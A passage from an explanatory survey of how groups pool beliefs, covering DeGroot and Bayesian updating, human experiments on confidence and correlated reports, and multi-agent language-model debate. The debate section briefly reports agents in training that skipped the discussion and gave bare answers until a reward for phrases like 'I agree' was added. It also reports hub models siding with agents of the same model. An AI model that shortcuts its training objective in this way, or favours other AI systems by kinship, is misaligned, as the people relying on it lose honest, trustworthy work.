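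If links run both ways and all agents give some weight to their own beliefs, they can produce any desired set of influence weights. Each agent gives every neighbour a weight equal to that neighbour's target influence and keeps the rest for itself. Suppose agent 3 on the line has ε = 1, so the targets are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Agent 2 then gives 0.4 to agent 1, 0.2 to agent 3 and 0.4 to itself, while agents 1 and 3 each give 0.4 to agent 2 and keep 0.6. Finding the targets is harder, and Hu and colleagues suggest that agents estimate them from their own stream of signals.

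When the hypotheses are hard to distinguish, how quickly agents adapt depends mainly on δ and little on the weights. Under Hu and colleagues' approximation, agents with δ = 0.01 need about 300 rounds to come within 10% of their final Φ, and halving δ roughly doubles this time.

Agents may also know that their models are rough. Hare and colleagues compare this to rolling several labelled dice a few times each and then having to identify an unlabelled one. In their version of the scheme, an agent's score for a hypothesis reflects how much earlier data it has about that hypothesis. When that data is limited, the score settles at a finite value however many new signals arrive, so the agents don't become certain from a model built on little data.

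### Listening less over time

People often rely more on their own judgement as they gain experience. Oukaci and colleagues ask how quickly agents can stop listening to others and still learn. In their model, the links are fixed, but each agent may change its weights and its pooling rule on a schedule set in advance.

They prove that everyone learns the truth if the attention agents give to others, multiplied by the number of rounds so far, t, grows without limit. This attention can therefore fall like 1/√t, but the proof doesn't cover a decline as fast as 1/t. Each neighbour must also receive at least a fixed share of the attention an agent still gives to others.

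An agent that reduces the weight it gives a neighbour too quickly may never learn the truth. Suppose an agent with no evidence starts at 0.5 and averages probabilities with a neighbour who is already certain of the truth. If it gives the neighbour a weight of 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, its doubt is multiplied by 3/4, then 8/9, then 15/16. The product of these factors is 1/2, so the agent's belief in the truth never exceeds 0.75. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its doubt would shrink towards zero. The condition is therefore sufficient for learning but not always necessary.

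Oukaci and colleagues illustrate their result with a committee of six that must judge whether a project is viable. The two engineers can detect only technical problems, the two economists can detect only excessive costs, and the two managers have weak evidence about both. All members hear each other's beliefs, but the weight they give to others falls like t^(−0.3) as the round number t grows, so by the tenth round each member gives itself a weight of 57%. In 300 simulated runs of each of four scenarios, the average belief in the truth rose from 1/3 towards 1, whether the members used the same pooling rule or different ones.

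In two of the scenarios, all members switched in the tenth round to harmonic pooling, which stays close to the lowest probability that anyone gives a hypothesis. Doubt then faded faster, because an engineer's near-certainty that there was no technical problem carried over to the others. Under arithmetic pooling, one uninformed member can slow the whole group as attention fades. But Oukaci and colleagues are comparing learning rates, and faster-fading doubt doesn't show that the committee would choose correctly more often. Harmonic pooling resembles the min-belief rule, which had a high learning rate but made more errors than geometric pooling.

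## Do people weigh reports like Bayesians or average them?

The agents in these models follow rules that researchers write for them. To find out what people do, experimenters study either how one person revises an opinion after hearing others or how accurate a whole group becomes. A group can be accurate even if its members revise their opinions in a far from Bayesian way, so evidence about one question doesn't settle the other.

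### How far people move towards others

In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people to estimate the number of animals in pictures shown for six seconds. Each participant then saw three earlier participants' estimates and could revise their own. The earlier participants came from the same online pool, so there was no reason to think they were less accurate than the participant.

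When the three others' estimates were close together, participants moved 42% of the way towards the others' average. Giving all four estimates equal weight would have moved them 75% of the way. They therefore gave 58% of the weight to their own estimate and 14% to each of the others, which Bayes' rule would justify only if their own estimate were about four times as precise as each of the others. When participants saw four estimates without having seen the picture, and so had no estimate of their own, their answers were close to the plain average.

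Participants' weights also depended on how many of the others roughly agreed with them. The experimenters kept the average of the others' three estimates at the same relative distance from the participant's own, but varied the spread of the estimates around it. When two were fairly close to the participant's own and one was far away, participants moved 37% of the way. When one was close and two were far away, they moved 28%. DeGroot agents with fixed, equal weights on their neighbours would have moved equally far in both cases. A Bayesian who suspected that some people guess wildly might also discount distant estimates, so this difference isn't necessarily a mistake.

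Overweighting one's own estimate doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate. If everyone keeps the same extra share of their own estimate and divides the rest using their original weights, DeGroot averaging takes longer but reaches the same consensus, because each person's influence on the consensus doesn't change. Overweighting matters more when people report only their choices, since someone who moves only partway toward others' estimates may not change their choice.

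### Confidence in groups of three

Meyen and colleagues tested confidence weighting with 21 students in seven groups of three. Each student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks, judged whether a fair coin or a coin biased 60% towards red had produced it, and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%. The students in each group saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent given the coin. They then talked and gave a joint answer and confidence.

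Each group did this twelve times. In six trials, one student's evidence outweighed that of the other two, so a majority vote and confidence weighting should give different answers. In 76.2% of trials, the groups chose the answer that the pooled evidence favoured. Weighted voting on the students' private reports also scored 76.2%, while a simple majority scored 66.7%.

The groups still differed from the optimum in two ways. They gave members more equal weights than they should have, and they were less confident in their answers. Meyen and colleagues measured the first effect by raising each log-odds weight to a power β, where 1 gives the normative weights and 0 gives a simple majority. They measured the second by multiplying the total by a factor γ. The average estimates were β = 0.67 and γ = 0.53. The table applies these averages to the four situations in the experiment and shows the resulting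 probability for the answer that the pooled evidence favours:

| Ideal private confidences | Adding log-odds | Averaging log-odds | Groups, as fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87%, 70% and 62%, all agreeing | 96% | 75% | 83% |
| 76% against 51% and 51% | 75% | 59% | 61% |
| 88% and 54% against 81% | 66% | 56% | 58% |
| 81% against 58% and 72% | 54% | 51% | 48% |

In all four situations, the fitted groups' confidence is closer to what averaging would give than to what adding would give. Their more equal weights change the choice only in the last row, where the evidence is nearly balanced.

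The data came from only seven groups. A comparison of models strongly supported the lack of confidence, but couldn't settle whether the groups equalised the weights. The students' private reports were also, on average, overconfident when the evidence was weak and underconfident when it was strong.

### Pairs, and what a stated confidence means

In a pair, confidence weighting means following the more confident member. Bahrami and colleagues studied this in 2010 with a visual task in which people answered first alone and then together. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, the joint answers were more accurate because the members shared how confident they were and used that to judge who was right.

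A standard model of such pairs, which *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out, also predicts when a pair will fail. Each member observes a difference, such as which of two images has more contrast, with noise of standard deviation σ. Each communicates the observation divided by σ, and the pair adds the two numbers. Let s = 1/σ be a member's sensitivity. The sum then contains the true difference multiplied by s₁ + s₂, plus noise with a standard deviation of √2, so

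pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

A pair of equally sensitive members is 41% more sensitive than either member alone. If one member is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is only 6% more sensitive than its better member. If one is a third as sensitive as the other, the pair is 6% less sensitive than its better member.

Unequal pairs do badly because dividing by σ doesn't discount the weaker member's observation enough. Precision weighting divides each observation by σ² and gives the pair a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below that of the better member. Even if one member were only a third as sensitive as the other, the pair would be 5% more sensitive than the better member alone.

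Real pairs seem to correct for some of this. *Does interaction matter?* compared pairs who talked with a rule of choosing the more confident member's answer. Talking was as accurate as the rule when the two members were about equally reliable, and more accurate when they weren't. People who talked also took into account how credible their partner's confidence was.

*Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same stated confidence can reflect different degrees of uncertainty in different people. Pairs can partly solve this problem by developing a shared scale for expressing confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes a study by Fusaroli and colleagues in which partners' ways of expressing confidence converged over time, and pairs whose language aligned more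 closely gained more accuracy. But if two partners of unequal reliability come to express the same average confidence, they will have roughly equal influence, when the more reliable partner should have more. A shared scale also doesn't help on questions where confidence is misleading. Koriat found that pairs kept relying on confidence on such questions and did worse than individuals.

### Reports that share a source

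Confidence weighting works only if the reports are independent. Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, tested whether people notice when reports aren't independent. They recruited 79 Americans online and analysed the answers of 74. They asked participants to imagine advising a political party on which of two candidates was more competent. Each participant first saw test results that favoured neither candidate, then the beliefs and certainty of three local people. Two strongly favoured one candidate and the third was almost neutral.

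The locals' beliefs were the same in every condition, but the story about them changed. They had formed their beliefs independently, or from the same town-hall meeting, or one after another, so that the third local's belief already included everything the first two knew. In the last case, a Bayesian should ignore the first two locals and move only towards the third. The table gives the average belief in the candidate whom the first two locals favoured, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral:

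| How the locals formed their beliefs | Bayesian model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| From a shared source | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| One after another | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Participants revised their beliefs significantly less in both dependent conditions than in the independent one, on a measure that combines changes in belief and certainty. They therefore noticed the dependence, but they discounted for it far too little in the last row, where it mattered most, and still sided largely with the two locals whose opinions were redundant.

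Participants also gave the locals' reports too little weight. When the locals were independent, their reports and the participant's own evidence were together worth more than 200 test results, but participants' final certainty corresponded to only about 50. Fränken and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the locals were fictional. Earlier, after seeing only a few results, participants had been far too certain.

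### Networks on which the two rules disagree

To tell Bayesians from DeGroot agents in repeated exchange, an experimenter needs a network in which the two would behave differently. Choi, Gale and Kariv (2005) found that Bayes' rule fitted the guesses of people in three-person networks. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) used seven-person networks instead in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that DeGroot agents in groups of three would make nearly the same guesses as Bayesians.

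The two rules lead to different guesses in this seven-person example, adapted from that version. A and B see only each other and C, while C also sees two more people. A and B have wrong signals, and the other five have right ones. When people report only guesses, a DeGroot agent adopts the majority guess among itself and its neighbours. A and B each see two wrong guesses, including their own, and one right guess, so they stay wrong forever, whatever C does. If everyone is Bayesian, A reasons that C sees everything A sees and more. So from the third round on, A copies C's previous guess, which is right because C saw three right guesses and two wrong ones.

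Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a group like A and B a clan, meaning that each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Once a clan of DeGroot agents agrees, each member's own guess and those of its fellow members always make up a majority of the guesses it sees. The researchers chose three networks with such features to make the two rules' predictions differ as much as possible.

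The experiment included 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. Participants drew a ball from one of two bags and then guessed which bag it came from. Each draw pointed to the correct bag with probability 5/7. Participants saw a diagram of the whole network and kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses, so the results didn't depend on memory. Games lasted six rounds on average.

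The table shows what participants did when the two rules disagreed. DeGroot's rule predicts 100% in the first row, and Bayes' rule predicts 0% in the others:

| Behaviour | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stayed wrong when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person failed to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person who could already infer the majority of signals still switched, as DeGroot's rule predicts | 94.5% | 60.0% |
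| A person responded to a neighbour who had nothing new to tell them | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence for DeGroot's rule than they look. Someone who never changes their mind would also stay wrong with their clan, and a Bayesian who doubted that others were Bayesian might have good reason not to copy them. The last two rows avoid both problems because they concern people who reacted to others when a Bayesian wouldn't have, whatever the Bayesian believed about them.

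Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated the mix of the two types that best explained all the guesses. The share of Bayesians was 10% in India and 50% in Mexico, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The students in Mexico were better educated, but the two samples differed in many other ways, so education may not explain the gap.

To see what these results could mean for group accuracy, the researchers simulated DeGroot agents on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with signals that were right 60% of the time. On average, between a fifth and a quarter of the agents became permanently stuck on the wrong answer.

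People also count evidence twice when they exchange numbers. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, in which people in four-person networks tried to estimate the average of everyone's initial signals. Their final estimates showed the double counting that DeGroot's rule predicts. By contrast, in a field experiment with Harvard undergraduates, Möbius and colleagues found evidence that people "tag" information with its source, which helps others avoid counting it twice.

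### Where neither rule fits

In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, Grimm and Mengel (2020) varied how much participants knew about their seven-person network. DeGroot agents use only their neighbours' guesses, so this knowledge should make no difference to them, but it changed how many participants guessed correctly. DeGroot's rule still matched more individual decisions than Bayes' rule did. Each rule correctly predicted the beliefs on which groups agreed only about 25–30% of the time. A model in which people rely more on their own signal when their neighbours are linked to one another fitted better. Relying more on their own signal in this way allows for overlapping evidence, but much more crudely than Bayes' rule does.

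In larger groups, people stick to their first guesses more than either rule predicts. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, ran 410 games in groups of 18, with signals that were right 70% of the time. Under both rules, people should adopt the majority of the first guesses they can see, including their own, in the second round. People already in the majority nearly always did so, but those in the minority often kept their first guess. Even when everyone could see everyone else's guesses, only 62% of those in the minority switched.

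Doubt about other people's first guesses can't justify this. About 92% of first guesses matched the person's signal, so a guess was right about 67% of the time. That makes a guess worth 0.70 in log-odds, compared with 0.85 for one's own signal. Suppose the 18 guesses split 10 to 8, and you are one of the eight. The other 17 guesses favour the majority by three, which is worth 2.1 in log-odds, and your own signal reduces this to 1.25. The majority still has a 78% chance of being right.

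In the third round, people also copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Agranov and colleagues tested whether distrust partly explained this, using a network in which one person, the gatekeeper, saw everyone. When they gave the gatekeeper no private signal and told everyone so, others copied the gatekeeper more often and the group became more accurate. A group of Bayesians could not have gained from losing a signal. This group gained because the gatekeeper had no first opinion to stick to, and the others knew it. Adding random errors, extra weight on one's own opinion, or a mixture of Bayesians and DeGroot agents didn't make the standard models fit.

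### Network shape and accuracy

Agranov and colleagues found that groups did best when everyone could see everyone else, though even these groups rarely agreed unanimously on the right answer. Networks with one central person did about as well when the initial signals were nearly balanced, but didn't improve when a larger majority of the signals was right. Networks built around one or two tight clusters often failed when the signals were nearly balanced, but matched the fully connected groups when the correct majority was larger.

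More links can make people less accurate when they guess in turn. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), participants saw either about a quarter or about three quarters of the earlier guesses. For the last eight people in each sequence, learning from others raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on the sparse networks and 4.1 on the dense ones. Early participants did better on the dense networks. Naive agents would produce this pattern, because on a dense network many later guesses repeat the same few early ones. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, participants all made their first guesses simultaneously, so seeing more of them meant seeing more independent evidence.

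For numerical estimates, the effect of social influence depends largely on how evenly influence is spread. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports an experiment that Becker, Brackbill and Centola published in 2017. Participants answered questions such as how many gumballs were in a jar, before and after seeing others' answers. Social influence could make the group's average more accurate in decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, but in centralised networks the result depended on how accurate the central people were.

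DeGroot averaging with equal influence would leave the average unchanged, so the improvement needs an explanation. Becker and colleagues' explanation is that accurate people revise their answers less. Suppose links run both ways, and in each round agent i moves a fraction mᵢ of the way towards the plain average of its dᵢ neighbours. Solving s = sT then gives

influence weight of agent i ∝ dᵢ/mᵢ

If everyone has the same number of neighbours, someone who moves half as far toward their neighbours' average each round has twice the influence. For example, suppose the true number is 100 and four people all see one another's estimates. Two start at 110 and move 20% of the way each round, while the other two start at 170 and move 40%. The initial average is 140, but the consensus is (2 × 110 + 170)/3 = 130. If the less accurate pair had moved 20% and the more accurate pair 40%, the consensus would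 have been 150.

Revising less therefore acts as confidence weighting, even if nobody states how confident they are. It would match precision weighting exactly if mᵢ were proportional to the variance of agent i's error. On a centralised network, the number of neighbours can easily outweigh this effect. In a star with 100 leaves, a leaf would have to revise a hundredth as much as the hub to have the same influence.

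*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found the same pattern among clinicians in evenly connected networks, where those with less accurate diagnostic assessments revised them more. This correlation doesn't by itself prove that accurate people had more influence. Suppose three people estimate 80, 100 and 120, the truth is 100, and each moves halfway towards the average of the other two. The most accurate person doesn't revise and the other two each revise by 15, although all three have equal influence. To show that more accurate people give their own answers more weight, researchers have to compare people whose answers were equally far from their neighbours' average.

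## AI agents that exchange answers and confidence

Language models now often work in teams whose members exchange answers, much like the people in network experiments. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over a few rounds. The team then adopts the majority answer. Such teams differ from the ideal model mainly because the agents' errors are correlated and their stated confidence may be a poor guide to their accuracy.

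The errors are correlated because debating agents usually have no private evidence. They read the same question, and they are often copies of one model whose answers differ only because it picks its words partly at random. Suppose such a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the rest, or 60% on average. A majority of 101 independent voters with 60% accuracy would almost always be right. A majority of 101 copies of this model would be right only about half the time, because it would almost always be right on the easy questions and wrong on the hard ones.

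In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how informative stated confidence is on a set of hard questions for two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 58% of the time for Qwen and 64% for Llama, compared with 50% by chance. Stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points for Qwen and 26 for Llama.

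### A debater as a counter of votes

*Debate or Vote* (2025) introduced a simple model of debate, which Zhu and colleagues adopt. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. In every round, the agent adds one to the count of each answer it sees, including its own.

Suppose five agents all see one another's answers, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of them answer correctly in the first round, everyone's counts become 7 and 3, and the chance of a right answer rises to 70%. If only two do, the counts become 5 and 5, and the chance falls to 50%.

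These changes cancel out on average. If an agent's counts add up to S, its chance of answering correctly is p, and it sees N votes, then

new p = (S × p + number of right votes) / (S + N)

All the agents have the same p, so on average N × p of the votes are right, and the average new p is (Sp + Np)/(S + N), which equals p. This makes the process a martingale. A single debate can raise or lower an agent's accuracy, but debate doesn't raise its expected accuracy.

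The update is a form of averaging in which new votes get less weight each round: a half in the first round of the example, then a third, then a quarter. It also involves correlation neglect, because it treats votes after the first round as new evidence even though they are random draws from counts that everyone already shares.

Voting helps, but it works best before the debate. A majority vote of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before they debate and 66.7% of the time after one round. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average after the debate, but the agents' errors are more alike, so fewer of them cancel out.

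Real debates only partly fit this model. In *Debate or Vote*, the average accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B agents changed by about one point or less between the first and fifth rounds on four of seven tasks. It fell by almost five points on both arithmetic and school mathematics, and from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Agents that merely counted votes would have shown no steady decline, so on these three tasks debate seems to have led agents to abandon right answers more often than to adopt them.

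### What confidence weights change

Zhu and colleagues then let each vote count in proportion to its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

new p = (S × p + total confidence of right votes) / (S + total confidence of all votes)

If right answers in the example have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, p rises from 0.60 to 0.65 on average after one round. According to their theorem, expected accuracy increases whenever right answers have higher confidence on average. This condition is slightly too weak, because a few very confident right answers can raise the average while most right answers get almost no weight. It is enough for right answers to exceed any given confidence level at least as often as wrong ones do.

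Weighting each answer by the agent's confidence improves on equal weights, but the normative weights are the log-odds of those confidences. On a yes-or-no question, two agents with confidences of 0.6 each outvote one with 0.9, by 1.2 to 0.9. With log-odds weights, the single agent would win by 2.20 to 0.81.

To get useful confidence reports, Zhu and colleagues trained the models by rewarding them when their confidence matched their correctness and when they answered correctly after reading the other agents' replies. During training, the agents began to skip the discussion and output only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree". After the confidence training, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones about 75% of the time, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell to 15–17 points.

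The researchers also tried to start debates with more varied answers. They sampled ten answers and chose five that included as many different ones as possible. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, which cover mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and science, with five agents and five rounds:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
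| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate, varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate, trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate, both | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Debate, varied first answers, trained without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Confidence training improves on a simple vote by one to two and a half points but takes much more computation. The last row suggests that for Llama, more than half of this gain could come from training the agents to pick good answers, whether or not they report confidence.

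The counting model doesn't predict that varied first answers help. If six of the ten sampled answers are right and the other four are all different, choosing five different answers cuts the right answer's share from 60% to 20%. An agent that only counts votes would do worse. Variety helps if agents can sometimes recognise a right answer when they read it, and the improvement over ordinary debate suggests that they can.

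### Network shape and self-weight

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put seven agents on different networks and asked them to judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. Each agent gives a vote y, which is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", and a confidence c. It then calculates

score = (α × cy + (1 − α) × the sum of its neighbours' cy) / (α × c + (1 − α) × the sum of its neighbours' c)

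and votes "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The self-weight α is the same for everyone. At α = 0.5, all votes count equally if the agents are equally confident. At α = 0.75, an agent's own vote is worth three of its neighbours' votes, so the hub of a star with six outer agents changes its vote only if at least five of them disagree with it.

The results for GPT-4o agents are below. In the star network, the hub decides after one round. In the other networks, agents continue until they all agree or reach ten rounds.

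| Network | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (hub's accuracy) | 69% | 75% | 77% | 82% | 77% | 71% |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 70% | 73% | 75% | 79% | 78% | 71% |
| Everyone sees everyone | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% | 80% | 76% |

Accuracy was highest at α = 0.75 for most networks and models, but there are reasons to doubt that the formula explains this. A hub with no better information than the others has no reason to count its own vote three times. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine points, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. In the star, the outer agents only send reports, so α shouldn't affect them, yet their accuracy varied from 65% to 77% across the five values. Under the formula, agents with α = 1 would never change their votes, but groups of these agents reached unanimity fastest. The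 models were probably also responding to the text they read.

The findings about network shape fit the theory better. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o agents took an average of 5.1 rounds to agree in a ring network and 3.4 when every agent saw every other. Han and colleagues report that denser networks also made confident agreement on a wrong answer more likely. Results in a star network depended heavily on how good the hub was, as they do under DeGroot averaging. Hubs also tended to side with agents running the same model, a problem specific to language models.

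### Resisting a wrong majority

When most agents start with the same wrong answer, debate tends to spread it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, try to prevent this by giving agents a memory of past debates in which the right answers are known. Before revising, an agent retrieves similar debates and estimates each peer's reliability:

reliability = the sum of (similarity × correct) / the sum of similarities

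Here "similarity" measures how closely the peer's current reply matches its reply in a past debate, and "correct" is 1 if that past reply was right and 0 if it was wrong.

In theory, the agent then multiplies the log-odds from each reply by a weight based on the reply's estimated reliability. Suppose two agents share a mistake, a third is right, and each reply is worth 1.0 in log-odds. Without weights, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, which favours the mistake. If the mistaken replies each get a weight of 0.4, the total is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which favours the correct answer. In practice, the researchers can't change the log-odds inside a language model, so they label a reply "high confidence" if its estimated reliability is above 0.55 and "low confidence" if it is below 0.45. The model then decides how much weight to give each reply.

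The agents also read the retrieved debates themselves. With three agents and three rounds, average accuracy over four benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 57.1% | 77.1% | 48.4% |
| Labels only | 57.6% | 78.2% | 48.4% |
| Past debates only | 58.5% | 76.8% | 49.0% |
| Both | 60.7% | 78.0% | 50.5% |

Jin and colleagues report an average of 47.9% for Gemma with past debates only, but their four scores average 49.0%. Labels alone added at most about one point.

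The full method helped more when most agents had started out wrong. In these cases, Qwen-2.5-7B's final accuracy rose from 18% to 29% on economics questions and from 17% to 27% on engineering questions. In engineering, adding the labels reduced how often right agents switched to wrong answers from 41% to 26%. In economics, that rate hardly changed, but wrong agents corrected themselves more than twice as often.

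### Do models weigh their peers by reliability?

Other recent systems also keep track records. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) starts by giving every adviser a reliability of one half, which gives their answers zero log-odds weight on yes-or-no questions. It then updates this estimate by Bayesian regression as it learns which answers were right, and lets an adviser's reliability vary by type of question. But a good estimate of reliability doesn't guarantee better answers. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) found that memories of peers changed whom agents consulted, but detected no gain in accuracy after the agents revised their answers.

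*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) directly measures how much a model responds to its peers, by telling it how many of its ten peers have accepted a claim and measuring the probability that it answers "adopt" instead of "decline". An agent that treated its peers as independent and equally reliable would raise its log-odds by the same amount for each additional endorsement. The standard prompt tells the model to be sensitive to peers but not credulous, so the measured response depends on the prompt as well as the model.

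Prompts only partly control how language models update their beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating by default, while smaller models were less consistent. All the models deviated from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it, but large models could imitate several non-Bayesian rules when prompted to.

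The theory therefore applies most directly when ordinary software collects the answers and calculates the weights. When a language model reads the reports and decides, a stated confidence or a "low confidence" label is just part of its input text, so the effect has to be measured for each model and prompt. The debate experiments also used models that are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the gains may differ for current models.

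### Agents that learn their weights from data

Agents can also learn from data how much weight to give each report. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, agents predict a number, such as the quality of a wine, from features such as its acidity and alcohol content. Each agent sees only some of the features, along with the predictions of the agents before it. It fits a linear model to all these inputs by least squares and passes on only its own prediction. Because the agent fits its weights to many examples with known answers, the weights automatically account for overlap between the reports it receives.

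The last agent can still miss information that the group has. Suppose y and x₁ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and x₂ = y − x₁. Both features together predict y perfectly, since y = x₁ + x₂. But agent 1 sees only x₁, which is useless on its own, so it always predicts zero. Agent 2 sees x₂, and its best prediction is x₂/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2. If a third agent then sees x₁ again, it can double agent 2's prediction, add x₁, and get y exactly. Features may therefore have to appear several times along a path.

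The main result concerns a path of D agents in which every block of M consecutive agents sees all the features between them. Let E be the last agent's excess error, meaning its mean squared error minus that of the best linear model with all the features. The 2025 paper proved that E is at most a constant times M/√D. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, improved this to

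E ≤ C × M²/D

where C depends only on the size of the features and of the best model's coefficients. If M is 10 and the constants are ignored, an excess error of 0.01 takes 10,000 agents under the new bound, compared with a million under the old one.

The proof relies on each agent being able to pass on the prediction it received, so errors never increase along the path. With least squares, the reduction in error from one agent to the next equals the average squared change in their predictions. If the error falls by only a small amount ε over a block of M agents, they all make nearly the same predictions. Each agent's errors are uncorrelated with its own features, so the last agent's errors are nearly uncorrelated with all the agents' features. No linear model can then do much better, and E is at most a constant times √(Mε).

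The path contains about D/M blocks and the total reduction is limited, so some block has an ε of at most about M/D, which gives the old bound. Bateni and colleagues apply the same argument to the second half of the path. If the excess error at the midpoint is δ, some later block has an ε of at most about δM/D, which gives a bound of about M√(δ/D). Setting this bound equal to δ gives δ = M²/D.

This general bound cannot be improved, except possibly in its constant. Bateni and colleagues construct examples in which E stays above a fixed level until the path has M² agents, and others in which E then falls no faster than M²/D. These worst cases require a different set of data for each path length. For any one set of data, they prove that E eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor with every M additional agents.

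The block size M depends on how widely the features are spread among the agents. Suppose there are 20 features and each agent sees a random half of them. A block of 10 agents then has at most a 2% chance of missing one or more features. If each agent sees only a tenth of the features, a block needs 66 agents to keep the chance that low. The bound on the required path length is proportional to M², so it becomes about 44 times larger.

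Adding agents in parallel can't make up for a lack of depth, which is the number of agents on the longest path. The 2025 paper extends the example with x₁ and x₂ to a longer chain of features, each useful only to an agent that already has information about the next. If every agent sees one feature and no path has more than D agents, some data of this kind leave every agent with an error of at least 1/(D + 1), although a model with all the features would have zero error. A hub that receives input from any number of outer agents has an error of at least 1/3 in such a case, because the outer agents discard features that look useless on their own.

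Real data can be much easier. In experiments with 50 agents in a line, predictions of wine quality quickly approached the accuracy of a linear model that used all the features, even when each agent saw only a tenth of them. On household energy use, the agents did almost as well, except when each saw only a tenth of the features.

In *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026), agents answer yes-or-no questions and pass on log-odds instead of probabilities. Each agent's log-odds are a weighted sum of its own features and the log-odds it receives, with weights chosen to make the true answers most likely. Adding probabilities wouldn't combine the underlying evidence in the same way. This paper proves a bound of M/√D on the excess loss, and the later paper improves it to M²/D as well.

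Bateni and colleagues motivate their work with chains of language models in which each agent reads part of a long document and sends one message to the next. Their guarantees don't extend directly to such chains, because these agents don't usually refit their weights on thousands of examples with known answers. But any agent that passes on only a conclusion risks discarding evidence that looks useless on its own. A language model can avoid this by including the evidence in its message, as agent 1 could have done by reporting x₁.
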